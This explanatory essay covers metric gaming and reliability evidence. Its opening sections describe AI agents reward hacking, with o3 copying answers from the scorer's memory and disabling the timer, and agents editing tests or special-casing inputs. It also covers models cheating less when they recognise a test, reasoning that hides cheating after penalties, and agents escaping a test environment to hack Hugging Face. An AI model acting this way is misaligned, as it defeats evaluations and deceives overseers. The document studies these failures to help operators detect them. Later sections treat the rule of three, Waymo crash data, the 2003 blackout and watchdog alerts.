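*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model gamed its scores in evaluations by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. One task asked for a fast program. The model's code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the function that made the timer wait for the work to finish. The program therefore appeared correct and almost instantaneous. In another task, the model redefined "equals" so that any answer matched the right one.

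METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. In the second set, the agent could usually see the whole scoring function, but the tasks were also harder. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this.

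*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without judging each run. It changes programming tests so that they contradict the written instructions, which means that a solution can pass only by cheating. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime.

GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks in a set based on large software projects, but only 2.9% in a set of short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, or counted how often the test had called a function and changed its output to match.

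Wording had a larger effect here than METR found. On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in over 85% of runs under loose instructions and in 1% when told to stop and report a faulty test. On the larger projects, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving the agent a phrase that ended the run and called for a human reduced it further, to 9%. This fits the earlier finding that agents disclose more failures when they have a way to report them, but the option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

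The newest models cheat far less in some tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. In one, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes, an agent had to free up storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports these rates:

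| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more when unwatched. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its benchmark score will be too optimistic, as Volkswagen's laboratory emissions results were.

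### Penalising what a model writes down

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating, which makes the reasoning a metric. If developers also penalise a model when its reasoning mentions a shortcut, they put optimisation pressure on that metric.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which such pressure had occurred. The run wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

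| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An operator who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. If cheating rose in line with the signs of it in the solutions, there were 126 cases of cheating at the end for every 100 at the beginning, and the number of silent cases rose from about 11 to 46.

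In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. The quoted passage doesn't give the length of the run. Google found the problem by analysing the solutions as well as the reasoning.

Removing the penalty may not be enough to keep written reasoning honest. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, openly available models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the task properly. METR suggests that when a monitor catches a model cheating, developers should fix the flaw in the scoring program instead of punishing the model. Punishment discourages cheating, but it also rewards any cheating the monitor misses.

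### Do some metrics resist pressure?

Several kinds of metric are harder to exploit than a test file the agent can edit. Each protects against some of the four mechanisms.

*Metrics the system can't write to* prevent direct tampering. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer succeed by editing them, and still performed normally on honest tasks. But the agents could still read the tests and write special cases for them. The agent that copied the correct answer from memory also needed only read access, so an operator should prevent agents from reading the answers as well as from changing the score. Strong agents may look for the answers elsewhere. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face in search of answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

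Write protection also doesn't help if a system can influence what the metric measures. GPT-4o couldn't edit its users' ratings, but it could raise them by pleasing the users.

*Held-out checks* are tests that the system never sees and nobody uses to train or select it. They correct for selection on noise. In the earlier calculation, the winner scored 4.6, but a second independent measurement would average 2.3, its true value. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests also reduced successful cheating to almost zero, though the agents did worse on honest tasks because they had less information.

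Held-out checks may add less as a way to detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge detected clear cases of cheating well and that held-out tests improved on it only slightly. The judges in ImpossibleBench did worse on complex code, catching 42% to 65% of cheats, compared with 86% to 89% on short problems. A held-out check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries 100 versions and releases the one with the best held-out score, that score is also inflated by lucky noise.

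*Random audits* compare a sample of finished work with the ground truth, so the system has no test to detect while it works. Because audits measure the goal itself, they can reveal all four mechanisms, as long as the auditor can tell good work from bad. An auditor who only reads the agent's reports would miss false success. The operator also has to keep the audit results out of training, or the system will come under pressure to satisfy the auditor.

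Using several dissimilar measures helps when their errors are unrelated. If the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates is chosen, averaging four equally noisy metrics instead of using one raises the true value of the chosen candidate from 2.3 to 2.9. If the errors correlate as strongly as those of Kohli's AI judges did, the true value rises only to 2.6. When errors are heavy-tailed, the median is safer than the average because one enormous error can't raise it far.

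METR's search for cheats illustrates the benefit of using two detection methods. On one set of runs, METR inspected unusually high scores and also had an AI model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cheats, the AI model found two others, and the score check found a fifth that the model had missed, so neither method alone would have found them all.

Random audits resist optimisation pressure best of the four, but they're slow and expensive. An operator can use automated metrics for routine decisions and audits to check whether those metrics still work.

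### Signs that a metric is separating from its goal

The clearest sign that a metric no longer measures quality is a score that rises while random audit results stay flat. The audit has to be large enough to detect a real improvement. Suppose an operator audits 200 cases a month and finds 90% correct. The difference between two months then has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the automated score rose by 2 points while the audit stayed at 90%, sampling error could easily explain the gap. If the score rose by 10 points, the metric would probably be measuring something other than quality.

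Other signs can appear sooner, though each also has innocent explanations:

| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A score far above anything seen before | An exploited flaw, or a rare large error | A real breakthrough |
| A score that drops when the operator replaces the tests | Special cases for the old tests | The new tests are harder |
| Fewer admitted failures, but no fewer in audits | Concealment | Chance, if the audit is small |
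| Good scores, but experienced users say something is wrong | A quality that no metric covers | Dislike of any change |

An operator should check the highest scores first, because errors are concentrated there. In the heavy-tailed example, candidates that score 3 have an average true value of 1.5, those that score 5 average 1.0, and those that score 10 average 0.4. An auditor who checked only ordinary candidates would miss this decline, because among them higher scores still go with better work. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies this relationship between rank and true usefulness as a warning of reward hacking in best-of-*n* selection.

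The same audit can help the operator decide how much optimisation pressure to apply. The operator can increase the number of candidates in stages, say from 10 to 30 to 100, and audit a sample of winners at each stage. If the winners' scores rise but their audited quality doesn't, the operator should go back to the previous stage.

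## How much a long clean record proves

An operator who can't audit every case may rely on a long record instead, such as 10,000 runs with no known failure. Under the *rule of three*, a system with no failures in *n* independent runs has a failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and the rule finds the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

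$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

$$\ln(1-p)\approx-p\ \text{ for small } p\;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. A system with a higher rate would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit, so a program that handles a million claims a year might still get 300 of them wrong.

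If the record includes one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. With two failures it becomes 6.3, and with three, 7.8.

### Correcting for failures the monitor misses

The operator only knows about the failures that the monitor detected. If it detects a fraction *d* of them, the chance that a run produces a detected failure is *pd*. The rule of three limits *pd* to 3/*n*, so

$$p<\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

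If the monitor detects one failure in three, 10,000 clean runs put an upper limit of 0.09% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.03% they would give if it detected every failure. If the detection rate *d* is unknown, the record gives no useful limit, because any system will have a perfect record if its monitor detects nothing.

An operator can estimate *d* by planting known faults, which also tests the alarms. If an engineer plants 60 faults in copies of real cases and the monitor flags 20, the best estimate of *d* is a third, but its 95% lower limit is about 23%. Using that lower limit raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.13%. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined result has only about 90% confidence.

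The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. If a monitor catches 90% of crashes and 10% of wrong answers, an engineer who plants only crashes will put the limit at 0.033%, but the limit for wrong answers is 0.3%. Calculating a separate limit for each kind of failure is safer, although *d* remains unknown for kinds that nobody thought to plant.

### The limits of testing by operation

Some systems have to be far more reliable than one failure in 10,000 runs. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion clean hours.

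In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. They calculated how long a test would have to run, on average, before even one failure occurred:

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
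| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier debugging experiment and estimated that one program would need 23 bugs removed to become this reliable, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Systems that receive few inputs can be an exception. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 1.3 years. But someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

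Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a system and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A record of 1,000 clean hours is good evidence about the next day but poor evidence about the next year. The chance of another 10 clean hours is 99%, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000, about a year, is 10%.

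### Driverless cars

The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This is the rule of three applied to miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

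Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's most severe crash category combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes in this category than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. These numbers imply that Waymo had about three such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper confidence limit for three crashes is about 0.03 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21.

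In a separate comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that between 2021 and 2024 Waymo's driverless cars had crashes serious enough to report to the police 68% less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Source |
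|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | Waymo |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | Waymo |
| Reportable to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues |

The comparison by Teoh and colleagues depends on judgement. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report crashes at all. The researchers therefore read each company report and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They judged that only 22% of the crashes in their sample, which included other companies' cars, were possibly reportable. They also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage.

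Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This probably makes Waymo's injury rate look somewhat better, because an empty car has no passengers to injure. It can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

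The results also vary by city. Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in the institute's study was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used rates for whole urban areas. If Waymo's cars spend more time on dangerous streets, the unadjusted comparison understates their safety relative to human drivers.

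Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so a car could beat this average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on these streets is strong, but it is much weaker for deaths alone or for other kinds of road.

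### What voids a record

The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software, and the company assesses each new release before approving it. Suppose the latest version has driven 10 million miles without a serious injury. That record alone puts an upper limit of 0.3 per million miles on its serious-injury rate, which is above the human rate of 0.21. The version would need about 14 million clean miles to bring that limit below the human rate.

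Earlier versions still provide some evidence. Waymo treats its crash record as a check on the process it uses to approve releases. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a process by its past products. If all *n* products met the required standard, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n*+1)/(*n*+2). After 20 good releases, this is about 95%. The formula assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful after a major redesign.

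Even a bug fix can make a system much less reliable, because it can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. An operator should therefore restart the count of failure-free time after any change to an agent's model, instructions or tools.

A record also applies only to the environment that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could predict the difference from tests. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, so Waymo's record is weak evidence about driving in a Minnesota winter.

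The rule of three assumes independent runs, so when failures cluster, a clean record is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs in 20 days, and its failures come from problems that affect a whole day, such as an expired password. The operator has in effect observed 20 clean days, and up to about 14% of days could still be bad. By the earlier formula for correlated readings, even a correlation of 0.01 makes 10,000 runs equivalent to about 99 independent ones, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.03% to 3%. Agents also tend to fail the same tasks every time, so repeating the tasks an agent can do provides little evidence about the others.

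### Averages that hide severe failures

A record that mixes easy and hard cases can hide the failures that matter most. Boston, Hanson and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) that an agent with 87% average accuracy may do routine work well but fail unpredictably on complex cases, where mistakes do the most harm. For example, an agent that gets 91% of 950 routine cases right but only 11% of 50 complex ones would average 87%.

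They propose a more detailed kind of monitoring:

- It scores the quality of the result, whether the agent followed its instructions, and the cost in time, computing and human review separately.
- It looks for problems within a single run, across many runs, and in the connections between the system's parts.
- It tracks how much the results vary as well as their average.
- It grades each problem on a four-level severity scale adapted from a US military standard, and sends the two most serious levels to a person.

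The team tried this on 220 runs of a simulated audit, planting one error in each of 100 runs. The system was already known to treat every document as an invoice and to send nothing to the part meant to compare documents. The monitors found signs of these defects. The team had expected variation in the results to reveal the planted errors, but the monitors' findings looked the same with and without them, so *d* was effectively zero for these errors.

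The severity grades reduced 10,453 findings to 243 for people to investigate, but 220 of these arose because the simulator counted hidden Mac files as missing documents. The grades also depended on which monitor produced the finding, not on an assessment of the harm. The experiment therefore supports early monitoring as a way to find badly connected parts, but it doesn't test whether averages hide severe failures in live systems.

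The arithmetic behind that claim is still a good reason to keep separate records for complex and routine cases. If none of the 50 complex cases ended in a severe failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 6% on their severe failure rate, no matter how many routine cases went well.

### Combining the record with other evidence

People who defend operating history as evidence reply that an assessor rarely starts with no opinion. Engineers have usually reviewed the design, tested the parts and seen similar products in use. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this earlier evidence with the operating record. The assessor states only the belief that the earlier evidence supports, such as a 90% chance that the system has no dangerous fault, and makes the least favourable assumption about everything else.

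Call that chance $\theta$, and suppose the system has completed *n* clean runs. If it does have a fault, let *y* be the chance that *n* runs would be clean anyway. The chance that the next *n* runs will also be clean is

$$\frac{\theta+(1-\theta)\,y^2}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,y}$$

Nobody knows *y*, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest answer. For $\theta=0.9$, that value is about 0.49, which gives an answer of 97%.

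| Initial belief that there is no dangerous fault | Guaranteed chance of *n* more clean runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

For Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no opinion, the chance was 50%. Part of the improvement comes from the initial belief. An assessor who began at 90% could have guaranteed a 90% chance of *n* clean runs before the system had run. The clean record then reduces the remaining doubt from 10% to about 3%. If the initial belief is zero, the method guarantees nothing.

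In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected combined evidence to help, but not enough to establish the highest levels of reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still thought there were limits to the reliability that could be established, but denied having set a single limit for every system. They also wrote that good engineering practice is better evidence that software has no faults than that it has a particular failure rate. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so it mattered more whether the program checking the answers was right.

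The main difficulty is justifying the initial belief. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses used to get systems approved are "so often wrong". Littlewood and Strigini earlier complained that nobody collects data on how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether an assessor who is 90% confident should be only 60% confident.

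A 90% chance that an AI agent has no faults at all is not credible. The assessor could instead claim a 90% chance that its rate of severe failure is below one in a million. After 10,000 clean runs, switching to this weaker claim lowers the guaranteed chance of another 10,000 clean runs only from 97% to 96%. But the weaker claim also needs evidence, and a perfect score on a 500-task benchmark limits the failure rate only to about 0.6%.

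## Checking that the monitor itself still works

A record with no alarms is evidence that the system was healthy only if the monitor was working the whole time. A failed monitor raises no alarms either, so an operator can't tell from their absence alone whether the system is healthy or the monitor has failed.

The outcome check in the earlier calculation missed 5% of faults, and an OK from it left a 0.26% chance of a fault. Suppose the check keeps displaying OK if it stops working, and there is a 20% chance that it has stopped. An OK then leaves a 1.2% chance of a fault. If the check has certainly stopped working, the chance of a fault is 5%, the same as before the check.

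### The alarms that stopped before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility whose operators relied on computer alarms to learn when a power line disconnected. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing a single event, but the rest of the system generally went on collecting correct data and passing it to neighbouring grid operators.

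| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's staff saw |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | No more alarms |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled program moves intact to the backup | A page to the computer staff |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Another page to the computer staff |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server | Start-up checks find every expected process running |
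| 15:32 | A second major line hits a tree | No alarm |
| 15:41 | A third major line hits a tree | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working | |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects, and failures spread beyond the region | |

The computer staff knew about the servers but not that the alarms had frozen, and they told the operators nothing about the servers. The operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. A neighbouring utility, AEP, called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms and so no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its own correct recordings as a "fluke".

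*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report by NERC, the North American grid's reliability organisation, puts the silent period at more than 90 minutes. The call at 15:42 came 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. One operator noted the loss of alarms in a log beside the time 14:14, but investigators couldn't establish when the operator wrote the note.

On a typical day, NERC notes, scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time. If that means 40 alarms in 90 minutes, arriving at random, the chance that 30 minutes pass without one is

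$$e^{-40\times 30/90}\approx 0.0000016$$

FirstEnergy had nothing to detect a failed alarm program. A program that warned the operators after 30 minutes without an alarm would have done so at 14:44, 21 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. It would raise a false warning about once every two and a half years. Real alarms probably come in bursts and slow down at night, so the limit would need to vary.

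The alarm failure was one of several causes of the blackout. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space below its lines, and the three lines failed while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits. FirstEnergy also didn't regularly calculate what losing another line would do. The regional coordinator, MISO, was using out-of-date outage data, and its own model of the grid had stopped working properly. NERC considers each of these causes necessary, so removing any one could have prevented the blackout.

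Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to act. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated from simulations that disconnecting enough customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service. It is unknown whether the operators would have taken such a drastic step.

### An alert that never stops

People are bad at noticing that something hasn't happened. A more reliable method is to keep one alert permanently on and have a separate service raise an alarm if it stops. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* gives the rule for Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program. Its essential lines are:

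```
alert: Watchdog
expr:  vector(1)
```

The expression makes the alert condition true all the time. The rest works like this:

1. The monitoring system sends the alert repeatedly, by the same route as a real one.
2. An outside service restarts a countdown each time the alert arrives.
3. If the countdown runs out, the outside service calls someone.

According to Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, the permanent alert can stop because of a wrong address, an expired password or a firewall. Any of these could also block real alerts, and without the permanent alert, the operator might not find out until an emergency. If FirstEnergy had sent a test alarm through its alarm program every minute, and a separate system had raised an alert after five minutes without one, someone would have known about the failure by about 14:20.

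The Prometheus rule doesn't use any measurements, so it can keep firing after the monitoring system has stopped collecting data. Allawala's *Monitoring reliably at scale* describes a stricter version at Airbnb that fires only while the monitoring program is collecting data correctly.

Meta (2023) describes MonMon, a program that inserts invented data into the live monitoring system. MonMon checks that queries return the data correctly, that an alert appears and that it reaches the engineer on duty in time. This synthetic transaction can detect a broken step in the alarm path that a permanent alert would skip.

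Scheduled jobs need a similar arrangement, because a job that never starts can't report an error. GitLab's *Periodic Job Monitoring* describes giving each job a unique web address to contact on schedule. If a job doesn't make contact, an outside service sends an alert. The job should make contact only after checking its result, for the same reason that a heartbeat should.

### Alarms that go down with the system

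At 9:37 a.m. on 28 February 2017, an AWS employee entered a command incorrectly and removed too many servers from S3, Amazon's storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that staff couldn't update the status of individual services on the public dashboard to show the outage until 11:37, because the console for doing so depended on S3. AWS informed customers through Twitter and a banner on the dashboard instead. S3 was working normally again by 1:54 p.m.

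AWS changed the console to run in several regions, but the dashboard had other dependencies:

| Outage | What the status tools depended on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, February 2017 | The failed storage service | No updates to individual services for two hours |
| AWS, November 2020 | A login service that had failed | Delays while staff used an unfamiliar backup tool |
| AWS, December 2021 | A congested internal network | Updates working only after 52 minutes |
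| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Systems that had failed in the same outage | First notice about an hour late |

In 2020, AWS's backup tool worked as designed, but its *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) attributes the delays to a manual process that support staff rarely used. In 2021, the dashboard tools failed to switch to their standby region. AWS engineers also lost their real-time monitoring data and had to search through logs, which slowed the repair (AWS, 2021). The account of Google's outage comes from Google's own report, as reproduced on the status page of Ventrata, a customer.

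An operator can look for such dependencies before an outage:

1. List everything an alarm needs to reach a person, including power, network, login, address lookup, message service and the phone itself.
2. Mark each item that the monitored system also uses or can disable.
3. Provide a second route that avoids the marked items.
4. Shut down the monitored system in a test and see whether the alarm arrives.
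5. Have the staff use the second route regularly.

Meta's experience raises doubts about how far to separate monitoring from the systems it watches. In October 2021, a network failure took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for more than six hours, and engineers couldn't reach their monitoring systems either. When the network returned, some of those monitoring systems faced four to ten times their usual peak load and worked poorly for several more hours. Meta considered hosting monitoring outside the company but decided against it. Moving everything would cost too much, and nobody could predict which data a smaller copy would need to include for an emergency. Engineers would also be less familiar with the outside system, and that kind of unfamiliarity slowed AWS in 2020.

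These are good objections to duplicating a whole monitoring system. They apply much less to a small outside service that only checks whether the main alarms still work. It needs very little data, and an engineer who gets its message doesn't have to know how to use the service.

Separate alert routes can still fail for different reasons. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, the gateway that carried all messages was down for nine hours, and three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A second program wrote a warning in a log without alerting anyone. A restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu's remedy was to report gateway failures by a route that the gateway can't disable.

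### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

Wu recorded the failures of that system from 9 April to 2 June 2026. It ran about 40 scheduled jobs, used eight suppliers of language models, and had 4,286 tests and 827 automated checks by the end. Wu counted an incident only if it reached the live system while the automated indicators stayed green, and only after a full written analysis of the cause. Twenty-two qualified:

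| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the one used for development | 1 | An older command program disabled a watchdog's own failure alarm |
| A program relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | The model left out one line, and every later field in a message shifted |
| An error or its cause got lost on the way | 5 | Three programs in a row reduced an exhausted quota to "HTTP 502" |
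| The system turned an error into false content | 4 | The invented platform crisis |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool couldn't see | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

The faults went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, depending less on how complicated the faulty code was than on how far the fault was from anything that could observe it. A later fault went undetected for about five months. Two jobs called a note-saving program with options it didn't recognise. Each time, the program discarded the text, saved the name of an option as the whole note, printed "recorded" and returned success. The operator found the 327 useless notes only when a count that should have been positive came back as zero.

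Wu calls the fourth cause in the table *fail-plausible*, meaning that the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable and false output. Unlike a gray failure, which gives the detector no sign of trouble, a fail-plausible one gives the reader a convincing sign that everything works. In the invented "Hugging Face platform crisis", a logging routine wrote error messages to the program's standard output, which also carried its results, so the messages ended up among the model's research notes.

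The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate channel, which took one short instruction. Blocking only the malformed character that caused the error would have let the next error spread the same way. Wu found that in nearly every incident, something triggers the fault, a design flaw spreads it, and something else hides it. The possible triggers are unlimited, so Wu recommends repairing what spreads and hides the fault.

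Fail-plausible errors can occur without a language model. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, the job fell back to a simple script, which sent leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had written it.

The human reader who caught about 70% of the silent failures noticed, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu therefore set aside 30 minutes a week to read the product as a user would, with no programming allowed. These sessions continued to turn up more problems than the automated checks did.

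Wu also examined whether the automated audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It would have prevented none and given partial warning of two. For 12, nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system. The checks Wu added afterwards would block repeats of 13 of the 15.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the sample excludes any incident that the audit prevented, so the study can't measure how often audits prevent failures. Tests found almost nothing on Wu's list for the same reason. It's still useful to know that most of the gaps were checks nobody had thought of, because running the existing checks more often would not have filled them.

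The study covers eight weeks of one system on one Mac. Wu owns the system and classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also helped write the paper. Nobody independent repeated the classification. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive reader. Silent failures occur in other systems too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that 53% of the public AI incidents it could verify were silent, though public records also leave out failures that nobody has noticed.

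### An automated reader with failures of its own

In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) reports an attempt to automate part of the human reader's work. Five fixed rules check for signs of past fail-plausible errors, such as server error codes in a news digest. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence word for word. A program discards any quotation that isn't in the text.

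In tests, the program's fixed rules caught all six known errors, raised no false alarms on four good texts, and missed all four errors of a new kind. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had produced no text for the program to read. It can take over the search for familiar errors, but it can't replace a person, who might notice unfamiliar ones.

Wu then ran the program on live output. It raised no alerts in 12 days, which could mean that there were no errors or that it couldn't detect them. Wu had decided beforehand not to count a quiet period as success, and so reported the program's precision as undefined instead of 100%.

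The monitor also had ten silent failures during the study, none of which its ordinary operation fully exposed. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a healthy document and reported that the document was cut off. In another, its test suite wrote invented failures into the live history for about two months. A setting meant to let the monitor's findings affect quality scores would have done nothing, because the program that started the monitor never loaded the settings file. Wu found this by tracing the setting before relying on it.

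### Old readings and places the monitor couldn't look

FirstEnergy's control room had paper charts of the load on important power lines. When the servers failed, the paper kept moving and the pens kept drawing the last valid value. The old value looked current because the pens drew it at each new point on the time axis, and there is no sign that any operator noticed the charts had gone flat.

A display can prevent this if each reading carries the time of measurement and has an age limit. If a sensor reports every 10 seconds, the display could replace the number with "no recent reading" after 30 seconds without a new one. The age has to be counted from the time of measurement, because counting from the time of display would have made FirstEnergy's flat lines look current. A frozen screen can't update its warnings, so the display should also have a clock that shows seconds, so people can see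 when the screen has frozen. FirstEnergy's screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds, but a refresh sometimes took 59 seconds.

An age limit doesn't help if a new reading is empty because something blocked the measurement. The longest silent failure in Wu's original study began when backups to an external disk failed with a permission error. Over several weeks, Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including a faulty disk format and a loose connection. The Mac's security system was blocking the scheduled program from the disk, and also blocking the diagnostic tools. These tools returned empty output, which the diagnosis program recorded as normal. By the time Wu found the cause in the operating system's log, the failure had lasted 60 days.

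Wu's tools now record errors separately and label a blocked attempt as blocked. Any check should have at least three possible results: "looked and found nothing", "looked and found a problem" and "could not look". Amazon's monitoring service, CloudWatch, calls the third "insufficient data". Its alarms changed to that state when it lost access to most of its data in November 2020, according to AWS. The operator still has to decide what this result should trigger. A short gap may need no action, but if the gap lasts longer than the system can safely go unwatched, the check should call a person.

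Without that third value, a check can give its best result because it has failed. Wu later found a whole group of these:

- A program for verifying an audit log returned "ok" after someone deleted the entire log.
- A search for leaked passwords gave the same "no leaks" message whether it had found none or been unable to run.
- A performance report counted two measurements that nobody had ever taken as passes.

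Wu found them by reading each check's code and asking what the check would report if the thing it verified had already failed. An operator can do the same without waiting for an incident.

### Breaking things to test the checks

Reading a check's code may not reveal that the code never runs. In Wu's system, 67 checks had their code in a field with the wrong name, so the program that ran the checks found no code, executed an empty instruction and recorded a pass. This went on for months before Wu discovered it by deliberately causing the fault that a new check was supposed to detect and seeing the check still pass.

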